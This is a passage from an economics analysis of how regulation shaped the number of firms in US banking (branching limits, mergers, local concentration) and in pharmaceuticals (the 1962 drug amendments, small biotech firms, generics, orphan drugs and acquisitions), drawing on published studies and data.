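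The study's main weakness is that it uses branches per bank as a stand-in for branching law. When two banks merge and keep their offices, the number of branches per bank rises automatically, so part of the link with mergers would appear under any rules. The merger figures also include mergers between banks that already had the same owner. Dean Amel and Nellie Liang, whose research Jeon and Miller summarise, found that branching law played only a minor role in explaining entry into some 2,300 local markets between 1977 and 1988.

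Even if the estimates are accurate, they do not show that in-state branching greatly reduced the number of banks. In one version of the model, branching's effects on new charters and on mergers are equal, so they would roughly cancel out. In the other, the effect on mergers is a quarter larger.

Opening a state to banks from the whole country, without requiring the same access in return, was associated with a clearly higher merger rate and no clear change in new charters. But the study treats every state as open in this way from 1996 to 1998 and does not control for individual years, so some of the increase could be due to other things that encouraged mergers in the late 1990s.

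### Failures, mergers and missing entrants since 1984

Between 1984 and the end of 2025, the number of commercial banks fell by 10,681, from 14,496 to 3,815. The table splits this period after 2009, when new charters halted. For the years before 2010, it assumes about 130 new banks a year, the average Adams and Gramlich found for 1976–2009, which includes some savings institutions. The number of exits in each period is the number of new banks plus the fall in the total.

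| | 1985–2009 | 2010–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks at start | 14,496 | 6,829 |
| Banks at end | 6,829 | 3,815 |
| Net loss | 7,667 | 3,014 |
| New banks (approximate) | 3,250 | 100 |
| Exits (approximate) | 10,900 | 3,100 |
| Exits a year, as a share of the average number of banks | 4.1% | 3.7% |

Over 70% of the fall in the number of banks since 1984 came before 2010, while new banks were still opening in large numbers, so a lack of new banks can't explain that part. Since then, banks have disappeared at almost the same rate, but hardly any new ones have opened. If 130 had opened each year from 2010 to 2025, there would have been about 2,000 more new banks. That is two-thirds of the fall since 2009, but less than a fifth of the fall since 1984. Both shares are upper limits on what the lack of new banks explains, because some of the extra banks would have failed or merged into larger ones.

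Mergers made up about four-fifths of bank exits in Jeon and Miller's data for 1978–98. On average, 4.0% of a state's banks merged each year and just under 1% failed. These averages weight all states equally, so the national share may have been somewhat different. The share also varies a great deal over time, as the figures for 2009 and 2016 in the first section showed.

The most recent figures look more like those of 2016, when mergers made up almost all exits. The FDIC counted 4,336 insured institutions, including savings institutions, at the end of 2025. By the third quarter of 2026 there were 4,205, according to Protos' *US banks face $486 billion in unrealized losses* (2026), a net loss of 131 in nine months. Only six banks failed in that time, according to the list in *أمريكا* (2026), an article in the Saudi newspaper Okaz. Even so, Sanneh's *Fifth bank fails in 2026 as drip of small-bank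 closures continues* (2026) reports that by August there had already been more failures than in any full year since 2023.

The loss of 10,681 overstates the loss of independent firms, because some mergers only combined banks that a holding company already owned.

Freedom to branch made many of these mergers possible, but it doesn't fully explain why so many small banks wanted to sell. *Too Small to Succeed?* (Zuluaga 2019), published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, reports that banks and savings institutions with less than $100 million in assets earned 0.96% on their assets in 2019, while every larger size group earned between 1.28% and 1.43%. The number of these small institutions fell from 6,654 in 1992 to 1,230 in 2019, with the asset cutoff adjusted for inflation.

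Zuluaga blames part of the decline on the growing number of regulations, which cost a small bank more in proportion to its size. The lower profits fit this explanation, but rising technology costs could also explain them. If regulation is responsible, it reduces the number of banks by encouraging mergers as well as discouraging founders. Mergers could also become quicker, as the FDIC proposed new timelines for reviewing them in September 2026 (Sanneh (2026), in *FDIC proposes faster merger reviews, preemption for state banks*).

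### Fewer banks nationally, as many rivals locally

Someone who wants a mortgage or a small-business loan can usually choose only among banks that operate nearby. The number of those banks may not rise or fall with the national total.

| Event | Banks in the country | Banks competing in the town |
|---|---|---|
| A new bank opens in the town | +1 | +1 |
| A bank from elsewhere opens a branch in the town | 0 | +1 |
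| A bank from elsewhere buys one of the town's banks | −1 | 0 |
| Two banks in the town merge | −1 | −1 |

Most states had let banks expand within their own local market all along, so lifting the limits mainly allowed banks to enter other markets. Kroszner and Strahan give this as the reason thousands of mergers did not leave local customers with fewer banks to choose from.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures competition in a local banking market by squaring each bank's percentage share of deposits and adding the results. A market with ten equal banks scores 1,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000. The average across American metropolitan areas between 1976 and 1994 was 1,909, about the same as a market with five equal banks. The country had more than 10,000 banks at the time, but a typical city resident had only a few serious alternatives.

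To see what changed when a state lifted its limits, Kroszner and Strahan used data from 48 states and the District of Columbia for 1976–94 to estimate

y = α + β + γ₁B + γ₂I + ε

where y is the outcome in one state in one year. The term α covers changes that affected the whole country in that year, and β covers lasting differences between states. B switches from 0 to 1 when the state lets banks buy branches anywhere within it, and I does the same when the state admits banks from other states. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ therefore measure what happened after each reform, beyond what was happening in other states.

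| Outcome | Average | Change after in-state branching | Change after interstate banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bank assets with owners active in other states | 34% | −0.7 points | +17.1 points |
| Local concentration (index) | 1,909 | −19 | −79 |
| Share of assets in banks with under $100 million | 19.6% | −3.1 points | −1.2 points |

Banks from other states took over a large part of the industry after interstate reform, but local concentration did not rise. Neither change in the concentration index is statistically distinguishable from zero, and a rise of much more than 100 points is unlikely given the margins of error. The share of small banks fell by 4.3 percentage points after the two reforms together, about half of its total decline over the period. Something else, such as technology, must explain the other half.

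This design avoids the main problem with comparing Canada and the United States, because it compares each state with its own starting point. However, it doesn't directly estimate the effect on the number of banks. It also measures local concentration only in metropolitan areas, so it cannot rule out a loss of competition in small towns.

Zuluaga found that in 2019, eight of the ten largest metropolitan areas scored below 1,500 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the Justice Department's threshold for moderate concentration at the time. None scored above 2,500, the threshold for high concentration. The five biggest banks in each area had increased their combined share of deposits, but from a low starting point. We would expect large cities to have the most competing banks, however, so these figures are weak evidence about the rest of the country. For a large company that can borrow anywhere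 in the United States, the national market matters more, and concentration there rose substantially.

The number of offices is an even less reliable guide to competition, because two branches of one bank do not compete with each other. Commercial banks had 57,227 offices in 1984, 90,117 in 2008 and 83,714 in 2019. *Branch openings outpace closings for three straight quarters* (Place, August 2026) reported the first sustained increase in branches in 17 years. This may make it easier for customers to reach a bank, but the number of banks is still falling.

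### How a limit on size affects the number of firms

Bank regulation affected the number of banks in two opposite ways. The need test reduced it by keeping founders out, but only by about 9% in 1960, according to the estimate in the previous section. Branching limits increased it by preventing banks from expanding into one another's markets. After states began to lift those limits, the number of banks fell by 53% between 1984 and 2009, even though new ones opened at a healthy rate. Failures and new technology account for some of that fall, but the lifting of branching limits would need to explain only a fraction of it for the limits to have had a larger effect than the need test.

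In general, a licence that limits firm size raises the number of firms if large firms would otherwise have an advantage. Lifting the limit can then reduce that number even if entry becomes no harder. The fact that America had 14,000 banks therefore does not show that it was easy to open one.

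## The cost of drug approval after 1962

Any company that proves its drug meets the standard may sell it, however many rivals it has, because drug approval has no need test like the one for bank charters from 1935 on. Approval therefore limits the number of firms mainly by making new drugs more expensive, slower or riskier to develop. Congress raised the standard sharply in 1962, so economists have compared the industry before and after the change.

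### From proof of safety to proof of efficacy

Before 1938, a company needed no approval to sell a new drug in the United States. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of that year required companies to apply first to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with evidence that the drug was safe. Congress added this requirement after a poisonous solvent in a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide caused a public disaster. If the FDA did not object within a limited time, the company could start selling. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, give the limit as sixty days, while Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, gives a maximum of 180.

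The 1962 amendments to the Act grew out of hearings that Senator Estes Kefauver began in 1959, where critics complained that companies sold minor variants of old drugs at high prices, with exaggerated claims. Peltzman doubts that Congress would have acted without the scandal over thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the 1938 law, but the manufacturer could still give it to some American doctors for experiments.

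After 1962, a company had to prove not only that a drug was safe but also that it worked as claimed. Before testing a drug on people, it had to give the FDA the results of animal tests and a plan for the human trials, which the FDA could change or stop. The company could advertise only the effects it had proved. The FDA no longer had a deadline after which a drug was approved automatically.

### Slower, more expensive and fewer new drugs

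Developing a drug became much harder over the following decade. The last row of the table comes from Peltzman. Grabowski and colleagues collected the other figures from several earlier studies and describe the data on approval times as crude.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Average FDA approval time | 7 months (1954–61) | 27 months (1967–74) |
| Time from first spending to first sale | 2.5 years (1954–58) | 8 years (1970–74) |
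| Development cost of a new chemical entity | $1.2 million (1962) | $11.5 million (1972) |
| Drugs in human trials that reached the market | about 1 in 3 (1950s) | fewer than 1 in 10 |
| New chemical entities a year | 41.5 (1951–62) | 16.1 (1963–70) |

The FDA's review accounts for only 20 months of the extra five and a half years. Most of the delay came earlier, while companies were developing and testing their drugs. The amendments required many of these tests, but companies might have done some of them anyway as the science of drug safety improved.

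The number of new drugs had also begun to fall before the law changed, from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress passed the amendments. Costs kept rising long afterwards. The book chapter *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry* cites estimates of $138 million per new compound in the 1970s, $318 million in the 1990s and $1.3 billion in 2005. These estimates must cover more expenses than the $11.5 million figure for 1972, or use later prices, but the trend suggests that the 1962 law was not the only thing raising costs.

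### Fewer than half as many innovating firms

Grabowski and Vernon (1977), in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, counted the firms that introduced at least one new chemical entity in each of three five-year periods. They measured a new drug's commercial importance by its sales in its first three full years.

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 233 | 93 | 76 |
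| Firms introducing at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Share of new-drug sales, four leading innovators | 46.2% | 54.6% | 61.0% |
| Share of new-drug sales, four largest companies | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Share of all drug sales, four largest companies | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

The number of innovating firms fell by 55%, and the number of new drugs by 67%. A fall in new drugs reduces the number of firms that introduce any, even if it affects every firm's drugs equally. Suppose that in the first period 40 of the 51 firms introduced one drug each, and the other 11 introduced the remaining 193. If two-thirds of all drugs then disappeared at random, about 27 of the 40 would have none left, and the number of innovating firms would fall to 24, almost exactly the actual number. If instead 25 firms had introduced one drug each and the other 26 had introduced eight each, the number would fall only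 to about 33.

The count alone therefore does not prove that small firms did worse than large ones. The four largest companies' share of new-drug sales is better evidence. Until 1966, it was about a quarter, in line with their share of all drug sales. In 1967–71 it was almost half, although their share of all sales had barely changed. If the law was responsible, we would expect a delay of some years, because many drugs introduced in the mid-1960s were already in development in 1962. But the later figure covers only four companies over five years, so one or two very successful drugs could also have produced much of the increase.

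Grabowski and Vernon found a similar pattern across 51 firms. In the first two periods, a firm's new-drug sales rose roughly in a straight line with its total sales. By 1967–71, new-drug sales rose increasingly steeply with total sales among the larger firms.

### Britain as a comparison

Regulation was one of several possible reasons for the fall in innovation. Companies may have used up the easiest discoveries in the 1950s, an explanation economists call research depletion. Thalidomide may have made doctors and companies more cautious regardless of the law, and better methods of detecting side effects may have made testing more expensive.

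Grabowski and colleagues pointed out that all of these factors would have affected Britain too. Britain had a strong research industry, and thalidomide had harmed patients there. But it changed its law much less in the 1960s. The United States had required safety reviews since 1938, while Britain introduced them in 1963 and did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971.

The comparison used the number of new chemical entities that each country's industry discovered and introduced at home per million dollars of research spending, in constant prices.

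| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If causes common to both countries tripled the cost of a new drug, something specific to the United States must have doubled it again there.

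To estimate that extra effect more carefully, they used yearly American data for 1954–74 and got

log(N/E) = −0.49 − 0.85D − 0.10T₁ − 0.15T₂

N is the number of new chemical entities in a year, and E is average research spending about five years earlier. D switches from 0 to 1 in 1962. T₁ counts the years up to 1960 and T₂ the years after it. The weight on T₂ is set to 0.15, the rate at which British productivity declined each year between 1960 and 1970, rather than estimated from American data. This treats the British rate as the rate at which American productivity would have declined without the amendments, and the additional drop as the effect of regulation. A weight of −0.85 on D means that the cost of a new drug rose by a factor of e^0.85, or about 2.3.

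Replacing the switch with the FDA's average approval time, which rose gradually, lowers the factor to about 1.9. The factor is between 1.8 and 2.3 in all their versions. They conclude that regulation caused more than a third of the total increase in cost.

The method probably understates the effect in one respect, because it treats the whole British decline as unrelated to regulation. British companies that wanted to sell in America had to meet American rules, so the amendments may have lowered British productivity too, and Britain's own safety reviews may have had some effect. Events after 1971 also support the conclusion. Between 1966–70 and 1970–74, as Britain began to require proof of efficacy, productivity fell by 58% there and by 26% in the United States.

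The method may overstate the effect in other respects. The switch turns on in 1962, so it attributes that year's low output to a law that Congress passed only in the autumn. The British figures include just two years before 1962, so an unusually good or bad year would change the comparison. The comparison with Britain also cannot control for causes that were stronger in America. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that the risk of malpractice suits made doctors less willing to prescribe new drugs after thalidomide, and this risk may have grown more in the United States.

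### Why large companies coped better

Thomas, one of the three economists behind the British comparison, later used the same control to study firms of different sizes. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas 1990) found that FDA regulation caused "devastating reductions" in the research productivity of smaller American companies, while the largest companies' productivity fell only moderately. The largest companies apparently gained overall, because reduced competition raised their sales enough to more than offset the decline.

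A higher cost per drug can hurt small companies more than large ones, even though all of them have to run the same trials, because companies can earn very different amounts from the same drug. The free-entry model assumes that all firms are identical, so in that model a higher fixed cost reduces their number without favouring any of them. Suppose instead that ten possible drugs would earn a large company 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, before development costs. A small company would earn half as much from each, because it has fewer salespeople and sells in fewer countries. If it costs 1.5 to develop a drug, the large company can profit from nine of the ten and the small company from seven. If the cost triples to 4.5, the large company can still profit from six, but the small company from only one.

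A higher failure rate also hurts small companies more. When one in three drugs in human trials reached the market, a company testing three drugs had a 70% chance of at least one success, if the outcomes were independent. At one in ten, that chance falls to 27%, while a company testing thirty drugs still has a 96% chance. The higher failure rate could remove many small companies from the count of innovating firms even if none closed.

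A fixed cost per drug should also push companies towards drugs with many potential buyers, and there is some evidence that it did. Peltzman divided the market into categories of drugs and found that the average category that gained an important new chemical entity made up 1.8% of all prescriptions before the amendments and 3.5% afterwards. Beckman (1968), in *The Effects of a Government Investigation on Marketing Practices*, interviewed executives at eight drug companies and found that most of the companies had cut back research on drugs with limited uses because of the government's requirements.

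Companies with operations abroad had a further advantage, because they could sell a drug in a less strict country while they waited for the FDA. American law banned the export of drugs that the FDA had not yet cleared, so they usually needed a foreign factory to do this. In 1967–71, each of the eight leading innovators had plants in at least eight foreign countries.

Large companies could also test drugs abroad first and then run U.S. trials of only the promising ones, which were needed because the FDA generally did not accept foreign results. Grabowski and Vernon report that fifteen large American companies tested about half of their new compounds abroad first in 1974, up from hardly any before 1966. A small company could instead license its drug to a foreign seller, but the expense of finding a partner and negotiating a contract would reduce its gain.

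However, large companies already had some advantage before 1962, according to Vernon and Gusen (1974). *Technical Change and Firm Size* applied the same model to 1955–60 and 1965–70 and found that larger firms were better at innovation in both periods, with a bigger lead in the second. William Comanor had earlier found the opposite for 1955–60, that large size made drug research less efficient. The amendments could have turned size from a disadvantage into an advantage if Comanor was right, but could only have increased an existing advantage if Vernon and Gusen were.

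### Larger firms without higher concentration

The industry's history helps explain why large firms had an early advantage. *The Evolution of the Modern Pharmaceutical Industry* (Temin 1978) traces the growth of these firms to the 1940s and 1950s. Under the 1938 Act, the FDA created a class of drugs that patients could buy only with a prescription. Companies therefore had to persuade doctors, who chose the drugs but did not pay for them. In the late 1940s, the Patent Office began to allow patents on antibiotics, and companies started to make and sell their discoveries themselves instead of licensing them.

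A large sales force became very valuable. Pfizer had ten salespeople in early 1950 and more than 300 by late 1951. Temin believes drug companies grew because of economies of scale in marketing, since their factories did not get bigger. Any advantage this gave large companies existed before the FDA required proof of efficacy.

Yet sales did not become concentrated in fewer companies. The four largest companies' share stayed between 22% and 28% in the two decades after 1947, and the eight largest companies' share fell from 44% in 1947 to 40% in 1968. Temin attributes this to the variety of drugs, which meant that no single patent could give one company control of the whole industry. A later version of the study, *Technology, Regulation, and Market Structure in the Modern Pharmaceutical Industry* (Temin 1979), also found no rise in profits relative to other industries.

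Beckman likewise found that the sales shares of the top four, eight and twenty companies declined slowly but steadily from 1958 to 1966. If the amendments had driven many small companies out of business, these shares should eventually have risen. But shares of total sales change slowly because most sales come from older drugs. New chemical entities introduced in 1957–61 made up 20% of drug sales at the end of that period, but those introduced in 1967–71 made up only 5.5%. The largest companies could therefore take over much of drug innovation for years before their share of total sales changed much.

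Smaller companies still had considerable sales under the FDA's stricter standard, even if they no longer appeared in a count of innovators. *Innovation and Foreign Investment Behavior of the U.S. Pharmaceutical Industry* (Cohen, Katz and Beck, 1975) studied 22 American companies that had either large sales or several new drugs. In 1972, other American companies made 26% of the domestic sales of all American drug companies. They also introduced 198 of the 452 single-ingredient drugs that American companies brought out in 1963–72. This total includes copies of drugs that another firm already sold, so a company could add to it without discovering anything.

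### Would innovation have fallen anyway?

Beckman found that the amendments had no observable effect between 1963 and 1967 on the decline in new products, which had already begun, although he expected them to reduce innovation in the long run. His finding of no short-run effect is more credible because the drug company Upjohn, which would have had an interest in evidence against the law, supported his research. But a few years is a short time to look for an effect on products that take several years to develop.

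It is also unclear whether the earlier decline would have continued. Peltzman's model assumes that companies have a target for their total number of drugs, which depends on the number of prescriptions and on spending on doctors, and that each year they close part of the gap between this target and the drugs they already have. The model, fitted to data for 1948–62, explains nearly all of the fall after 1959. It predicts a recovery to an average of 41 new chemical entities a year for 1963–70. Companies introduced about 16 a year, and Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

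This conclusion is too strong. Grabowski and colleagues object that the model considers only the demand for new drugs and leaves out the depletion of research opportunities, greater caution after thalidomide and more expensive safety science. Britain's threefold fall in productivity suggests these causes contributed a good deal.

Research depletion is hard to measure directly, so Martin Baily, another economist, used the number of drugs introduced in earlier years as a stand-in, on the theory that each discovery leaves fewer to make. With data up to 1969, both depletion and regulation had a clear effect. When Grabowski and colleagues added data up to 1974, the effect of depletion nearly vanished. That may be because past discoveries are a poor measure of depletion, not because depletion did not happen. Cohen and colleagues concluded that the amendments raised research costs, but that companies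 had also exhausted knowledge built up over many years.

Peltzman mainly asked whether the amendments helped patients. He estimated that patients lost much more from effective drugs that never appeared than they saved by not buying ineffective ones, and that the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. The estimate leaves out any gain in drug safety and does not directly measure the effect on the number of firms. Patients could have lost a similar amount whether the same companies each introduced fewer drugs or fewer companies each introduced the same number.

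### How much of the fall in innovating firms was due to the licence?

None of these studies estimates how many innovating firms the amendments removed. The free-entry model gives a rough answer if we treat F as the cost of developing one new drug and start with the 51 firms of 1957–61. N + 1 then starts at 52 and falls in inverse proportion to the square root of F. The British comparison suggests that the American law doubled F and other causes tripled it.

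| Change in the cost of a new drug | Innovating firms in the model |
|---|---|
| No change | 51 |
| Doubled by the amendments | 35 |
| Tripled by other causes | 29 |
| Both, a sixfold increase | 20 |

The model's 20 firms are close to the 23 that Grabowski and Vernon counted in 1967–71, though this must be partly luck, because the model ignores the growth of the drug market and the differences between firms. If the other causes would have raised costs anyway, the amendments reduced the number of firms in the model from 29 to 20, a loss of nine. If the amendments had been the only change, they would have removed 16. The amendments therefore account for about 30% to 50% of the model's total loss of 31 firms. Applied to the 28 firms that actually disappeared from the count, that share is between eight and 14 firms.

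The true share could be higher, because Thomas found that regulation hurt small companies most, and small companies are the most likely to drop out of the count. It could also be lower, because the number of new drugs had already fallen by more than half from its 1959 peak before the law passed. A third to a half therefore seems a reasonable but uncertain estimate.

The estimate covers only companies that introduced new chemical entities. The sales figures contain no evidence that the amendments greatly reduced the total number of drug companies by the early 1970s. Many biotechnology companies later entered under the same basic requirements, and a 1984 law made entry easier for generic companies by removing the need to repeat the original trials.

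## Small drug companies since the 1980s

The cost of developing a new drug kept rising long after the 1962 amendments. Comanor and Scherer (2012), in *Mergers and Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, report that research spending, adjusted for inflation, grew by about 7% a year between 1970 and 2010, a fifteenfold increase, while the number of new drugs approved in the United States grew only slightly. In the free-entry model, such a rise in the cost per drug would leave room for far fewer firms unless demand grew just as fast. But the number of companies developing drugs has grown severalfold since 2001, partly because many can enter without paying the full cost of getting a drug approved.

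### More companies with new drugs

The number of American firms active in prescription drugs had stayed flat or fallen since 1960, according to a National Academies report from the early 1980s. New drugs nevertheless came from a widening group of companies. *New Drug Innovation and Pharmaceutical Industry Structure* (DiMasi 2000) covers every new chemical entity the FDA approved between 1963 and 1999. Approvals were spread fairly widely among companies and became less concentrated over time. The ranking of companies by number of new drugs changed a good deal, although a few stayed near the top for long periods.

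This seems to conflict with Grabowski and Vernon's finding that the four largest companies' share of new-drug sales had doubled by 1967–71. But they measured sales and DiMasi counted approvals, so large companies could have had the most valuable drugs even if other companies got most of the approvals. Grabowski and Vernon's data also end in 1971, and the large companies' advantage may have faded after that.

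It might have faded partly because success with one type of drug rarely carries over to the next. *Market Structure and Drug Innovation* (2004) gives the example of companies that had leading antidepressants or statins but failed to lead in newer types of drug. When the patent on a best-selling drug expired, the company usually lost its position in that market too. Each new type of drug therefore gave other companies a chance.

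The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) lists 46 drugs approved in 2025 whose active ingredients were new to the American market. RTTNews' *Novel Drugs Approved By The FDA In 2025* names 41 developers for them. They include Alnylam, which discovered the haemophilia drug Qfitlia, although Sanofi, also on the list, holds the approval. Twelve of the drugs are biologics, large molecules usually made in living cells, which counts of new chemical entities generally leave out. Excluding the biologics and crediting Qfitlia to Sanofi leaves 30 companies. Grabowski and Vernon found only 23 innovating firms over the five years 1967–71.

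### Thousands of companies try, but few win an approval

Far more companies work on drugs than ever get one approved. *Pharma R&D Annual Review 2026* (Lloyd, 2026) counts 7,057 companies worldwide with a drug in development in January 2026, up from 1,198 in 2001. A newer method that counts only companies currently developing a drug themselves gives 6,652. About 41% of the companies are headquartered in the United States.

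Most of these companies are tiny. Lloyd found 2,976 with a single drug and 1,075 with two, together 57% of the total. Almost half of all drugs in development had not yet reached human trials. The count therefore measures how many companies have started, many of which have not yet faced the expensive part of the FDA's requirements.

Between 1950 and 2008, 261 companies and other organisations won approval for a new drug, but 156 of them no longer existed by the end of that period. The remaining 105 made up only 2.4% of the more than 4,300 companies then working on drugs. This share doesn't measure a company's chance of success, because many of the 4,300 were young and still had drugs in trials.

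Small companies made up 211 of the 261 but produced only a third of the 1,222 new drugs. Just 21 companies produced half.

Michael Kinch of Washington University found that fewer than half of the companies with one approved new drug (106 of 223) later gained a second, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug and device regulation. Those that did generally took six to eight years.

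### Developing a drug part of the way

A small company can pay for the early research and then sell or license the drug to a larger company, which pays for the late trials and the sales force. Suppose early work costs $50 million and has a one-in-five chance of producing a promising drug. Late trials cost $400 million and succeed half the time, and a successful drug is worth $1.5 billion to a large company. Before the late trials, the large company expects the drug to bring in $750 million on average. Subtracting the $400 million for trials, it can pay up to $350 million for the drug.

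If the buyer pays $300 million, the small company can expect $60 million on average from its $50 million investment. Suppose, as in the previous section's example, that the drug would be worth only half as much to the small company. If the company ran the late trials itself, it would spend $400 million to bring in $375 million on average, so it would do better to drop the drug. It therefore has reason to start only because it can sell. Selling doesn't change the total cost of approval, but it means the small company has to raise $50 million instead of $450 million.

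Pfizer's purchase of Metsera, listed in PharmaCompass' *Top news of 2025*, is a real example. Metsera was a small company with obesity drugs in trials but none on the market. Pfizer paid $65.60 a share in cash and promised up to $20.65 more if the drugs reached certain goals, which valued the company at up to about $10 billion. Metsera's shareholders therefore got 76% of the maximum price before the FDA had approved any of its drugs. Pfizer took over the cost of the remaining trials and most of the risk that they would fail.

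A purchase like this removes one independent company, whereas licensing a drug leaves the seller in business. PharmaCompass also reports that Pfizer agreed to pay up to $2.1 billion for the rights to an experimental weight-loss drug from YaoPharma, a subsidiary of the large Chinese group Shanghai Fosun. In such deals, the full sum is usually due only if the drug succeeds at every stage.

The buyer can be another small company. In 2023, Citeline's *IQVIA Notes Increasing Share Of Deals Between Smaller Biopharmas* reported that roughly two-thirds of deals were between two small companies.

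Small companies' share of discoveries has grown. IQVIA Institute's *Expanding Options for Emerging Biopharma in the U.S.* (2025) studies companies that spend less than $200 million a year on research and have less than $500 million in sales. They originated 43.5% of the new drugs launched worldwide in 2005–09 and 65% in 2020–24. In the later period, they filed for approval of 126 of the 273 new drugs launched in the United States, or 46%. The two shares cover different sets of drugs, but the gap suggests that small companies still hand over many of their discoveries before approval.

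Those that continue alone may be able to run cheaper trials. The IQVIA Institute found that small companies were more productive than large ones despite a lower success rate, because their trials were faster and less complex. Comparing a large company with one successful small company exaggerates the difference, because it leaves out the money that other small companies spent on drugs that failed. For example, between 2000 and 2008, Pfizer spent $60 billion on research and won nine approvals, while a small company called Progenics spent $400 million and won one.

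This route also depends on investors who will pay for early research. Ropes & Gray's *From Volatility to Vitality* (2026) reports that venture funding rounds kept growing for companies with drugs in mid-stage trials or later, but lagged for those at earlier stages. If the trend continues, fewer companies may get far enough to have something to sell.

### Cheaper approval for copies

The second way to enter is to copy an existing drug. Before 1984, a company that wanted to sell a copy of a drug first approved after 1962 generally had to provide its own evidence that the drug was safe and effective, even though the FDA already accepted that it worked. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 let generic makers show instead that their copy was equivalent, meaning that it had the same active ingredient and the body absorbed it in the same way. The Act also extended some patents to compensate the original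 drugs' developers.

Trials of a new drug are partly a technical cost, but repeating them for a copy was almost entirely a licensing cost. Suppose that in the free-entry model, making a copy has a technical cost of 1 and repeating the trials costs 24. Removing the repeated trials then raises the number of firms the market supports from one to nine.

Generic drugs became much more common. *How Increased Competition from Generic Drugs Has Affected Prices and Returns in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Congressional Budget Office, 1998) reports that only 35% of top-selling drugs with expired patents had generic versions in 1983, but nearly all did by 1998. Generics' share of the pills and other units sold on prescription rose from 19% in 1984 to 43% in 1996.

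New drugs are a useful comparison, because the Act did not relax the standard for them. According to *A Comprehensive Map of FDA-Approved Pharmaceutical Products*, annual generic approvals rose from 1982 to a peak in 1988, while approvals of other new products stayed fairly stable. But the rise started before the Act, so the Act cannot explain all of it. Demand for generics was also growing, as states let pharmacists replace brand-name drugs with cheaper copies.

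These figures show that many more drugs faced competition, but not how many companies provided it, since one generic maker can copy hundreds of drugs.

### Help for rare diseases

The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 made it cheaper to meet the standard of proof for drugs that treat diseases affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans, without changing the standard itself. It gave companies a tax credit for half the cost of human trials, and Congress cut the credit to a quarter of the cost from 2018. For seven years after a company wins approval, the FDA generally will not approve the same drug for the same disease from anyone else. Trials for rare diseases also tend to be smaller because there are fewer patients to recruit.

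Half of the new drugs on the FDA's 2025 list had orphan status. Comparing the developers with Lloyd's list of the 25 companies with the most drugs in development gives some idea of who benefits. The table counts Qfitlia as Sanofi's.

| New drugs approved in 2025 | Orphan status | No orphan status |
|---|---|---|
| From the 25 companies with the most drugs in development | 5 | 12 |
| From other companies | 18 | 11 |

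Companies outside the top 25 received 78% of the orphan approvals but only 48% of the others. We would expect this if lower costs helped smaller companies most, but one year is a small sample, and some companies outside the top 25 are still large.

The share of approvals with orphan status varies from year to year, and fell from 56% in 2018 to 41% in 2019 (Schwartz, Kraft and Kinch, 2020, *2019 year in review*). But the long-term trend is upwards, and *2024 in Review* (Kinch, Kraft and Schwartz, 2025) reports that approvals using the Act's incentives reached a new high in 2024. The number of rare diseases for which companies were developing drugs also doubled, from 389 in 2013 to 792 in 2025.

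The Act probably isn't the only cause. Lloyd points out that companies can often charge high prices for these drugs, which would attract them even without a tax credit. Many cancers also count as rare, and large companies have other strong reasons to work on them. The seven years of protection give a company a reason to develop a drug that few patients need, but they also keep out anyone who wants to sell a copy.

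### When large companies buy small ones

Many small companies that bring a drug to market do not stay independent. The IQVIA Institute followed 176 small companies that launched 197 new drugs in the United States over ten years. Larger companies bought 58 of them for a total of more than $171 billion, including $39 billion for Alexion and $21 billion for Immunomedics. Another 69 kept their drug and stayed in business, 21 licensed their drug to a larger company, and 28 had other outcomes, including failure.

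Acquisitions helped slow the growth in the number of companies with approved drugs. RAPS reports that 118 companies joined this group in the first decade of the century and 124 left it because they merged, were bought or exited the market. In 2019, 25 companies disappeared, leaving 146 that had contributed to the research or development of an approved drug. Kinch and colleagues found that by 2024 consolidation had slowed to its lowest rate in two decades.

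However, purchases can encourage entry. Founders and investors put money into a small company partly because they hope to sell it, so a ban on purchases would keep some companies from disappearing but stop others from starting.

Purchases do more harm when the buyer wants to stop the drug. Suppose an incumbent earns 10 from the only drug for a disease. A small company could develop a rival drug for 3, after which each company would earn 4. The small company would gain 1, so it would go ahead, and the incumbent would lose 6. If the incumbent bought the project and sold both drugs, it would earn 11, only 1 more than before. That wouldn't cover the development cost of 3, so it would end the project instead. Any purchase price between 1 and 6 would leave both companies better off, but patients would lose a second drug and the lower prices from competition.

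In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) studied the histories of thousands of drug projects and found that buyers were less likely to continue a project if it overlapped with a drug they already had. The effect was stronger if the buyer faced little competition or the patent on its own drug had many years left. Many projects end because the drug doesn't work, but that would not explain why buyers ended more of them when they had more to lose from a rival.

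"Killer Acquisitions" estimates that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions in its sample were meant to end a rival drug project. These deals were unusually common just below the size at which antitrust authorities would have reviewed them, so the authorities may have missed many of them.

It therefore matters who the buyer is. Novo Nordisk, which already sold the obesity drug Wegovy, also bid for Metsera and would have had a reason to delay a rival drug, whereas Pfizer had no obesity drug on the market to protect.

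Generic makers have merged as well. Teva bought Allergan's generics business in 2016 for about $40 billion, and Mylan combined with Pfizer's Upjohn division in 2020 to form Viatris. Cheap approval helps new sellers enter but doesn't stop existing ones from merging.

### Researching, holding an approval and selling

How much the number of drug companies has grown depends on what the companies do.

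| Companies counted | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| With a drug in development, worldwide | 1,198 (2001) | 7,057 (January 2026) |
| Holding at least one approved new drug | fewer than 60 (1980) | more than 90 (about 2013) |
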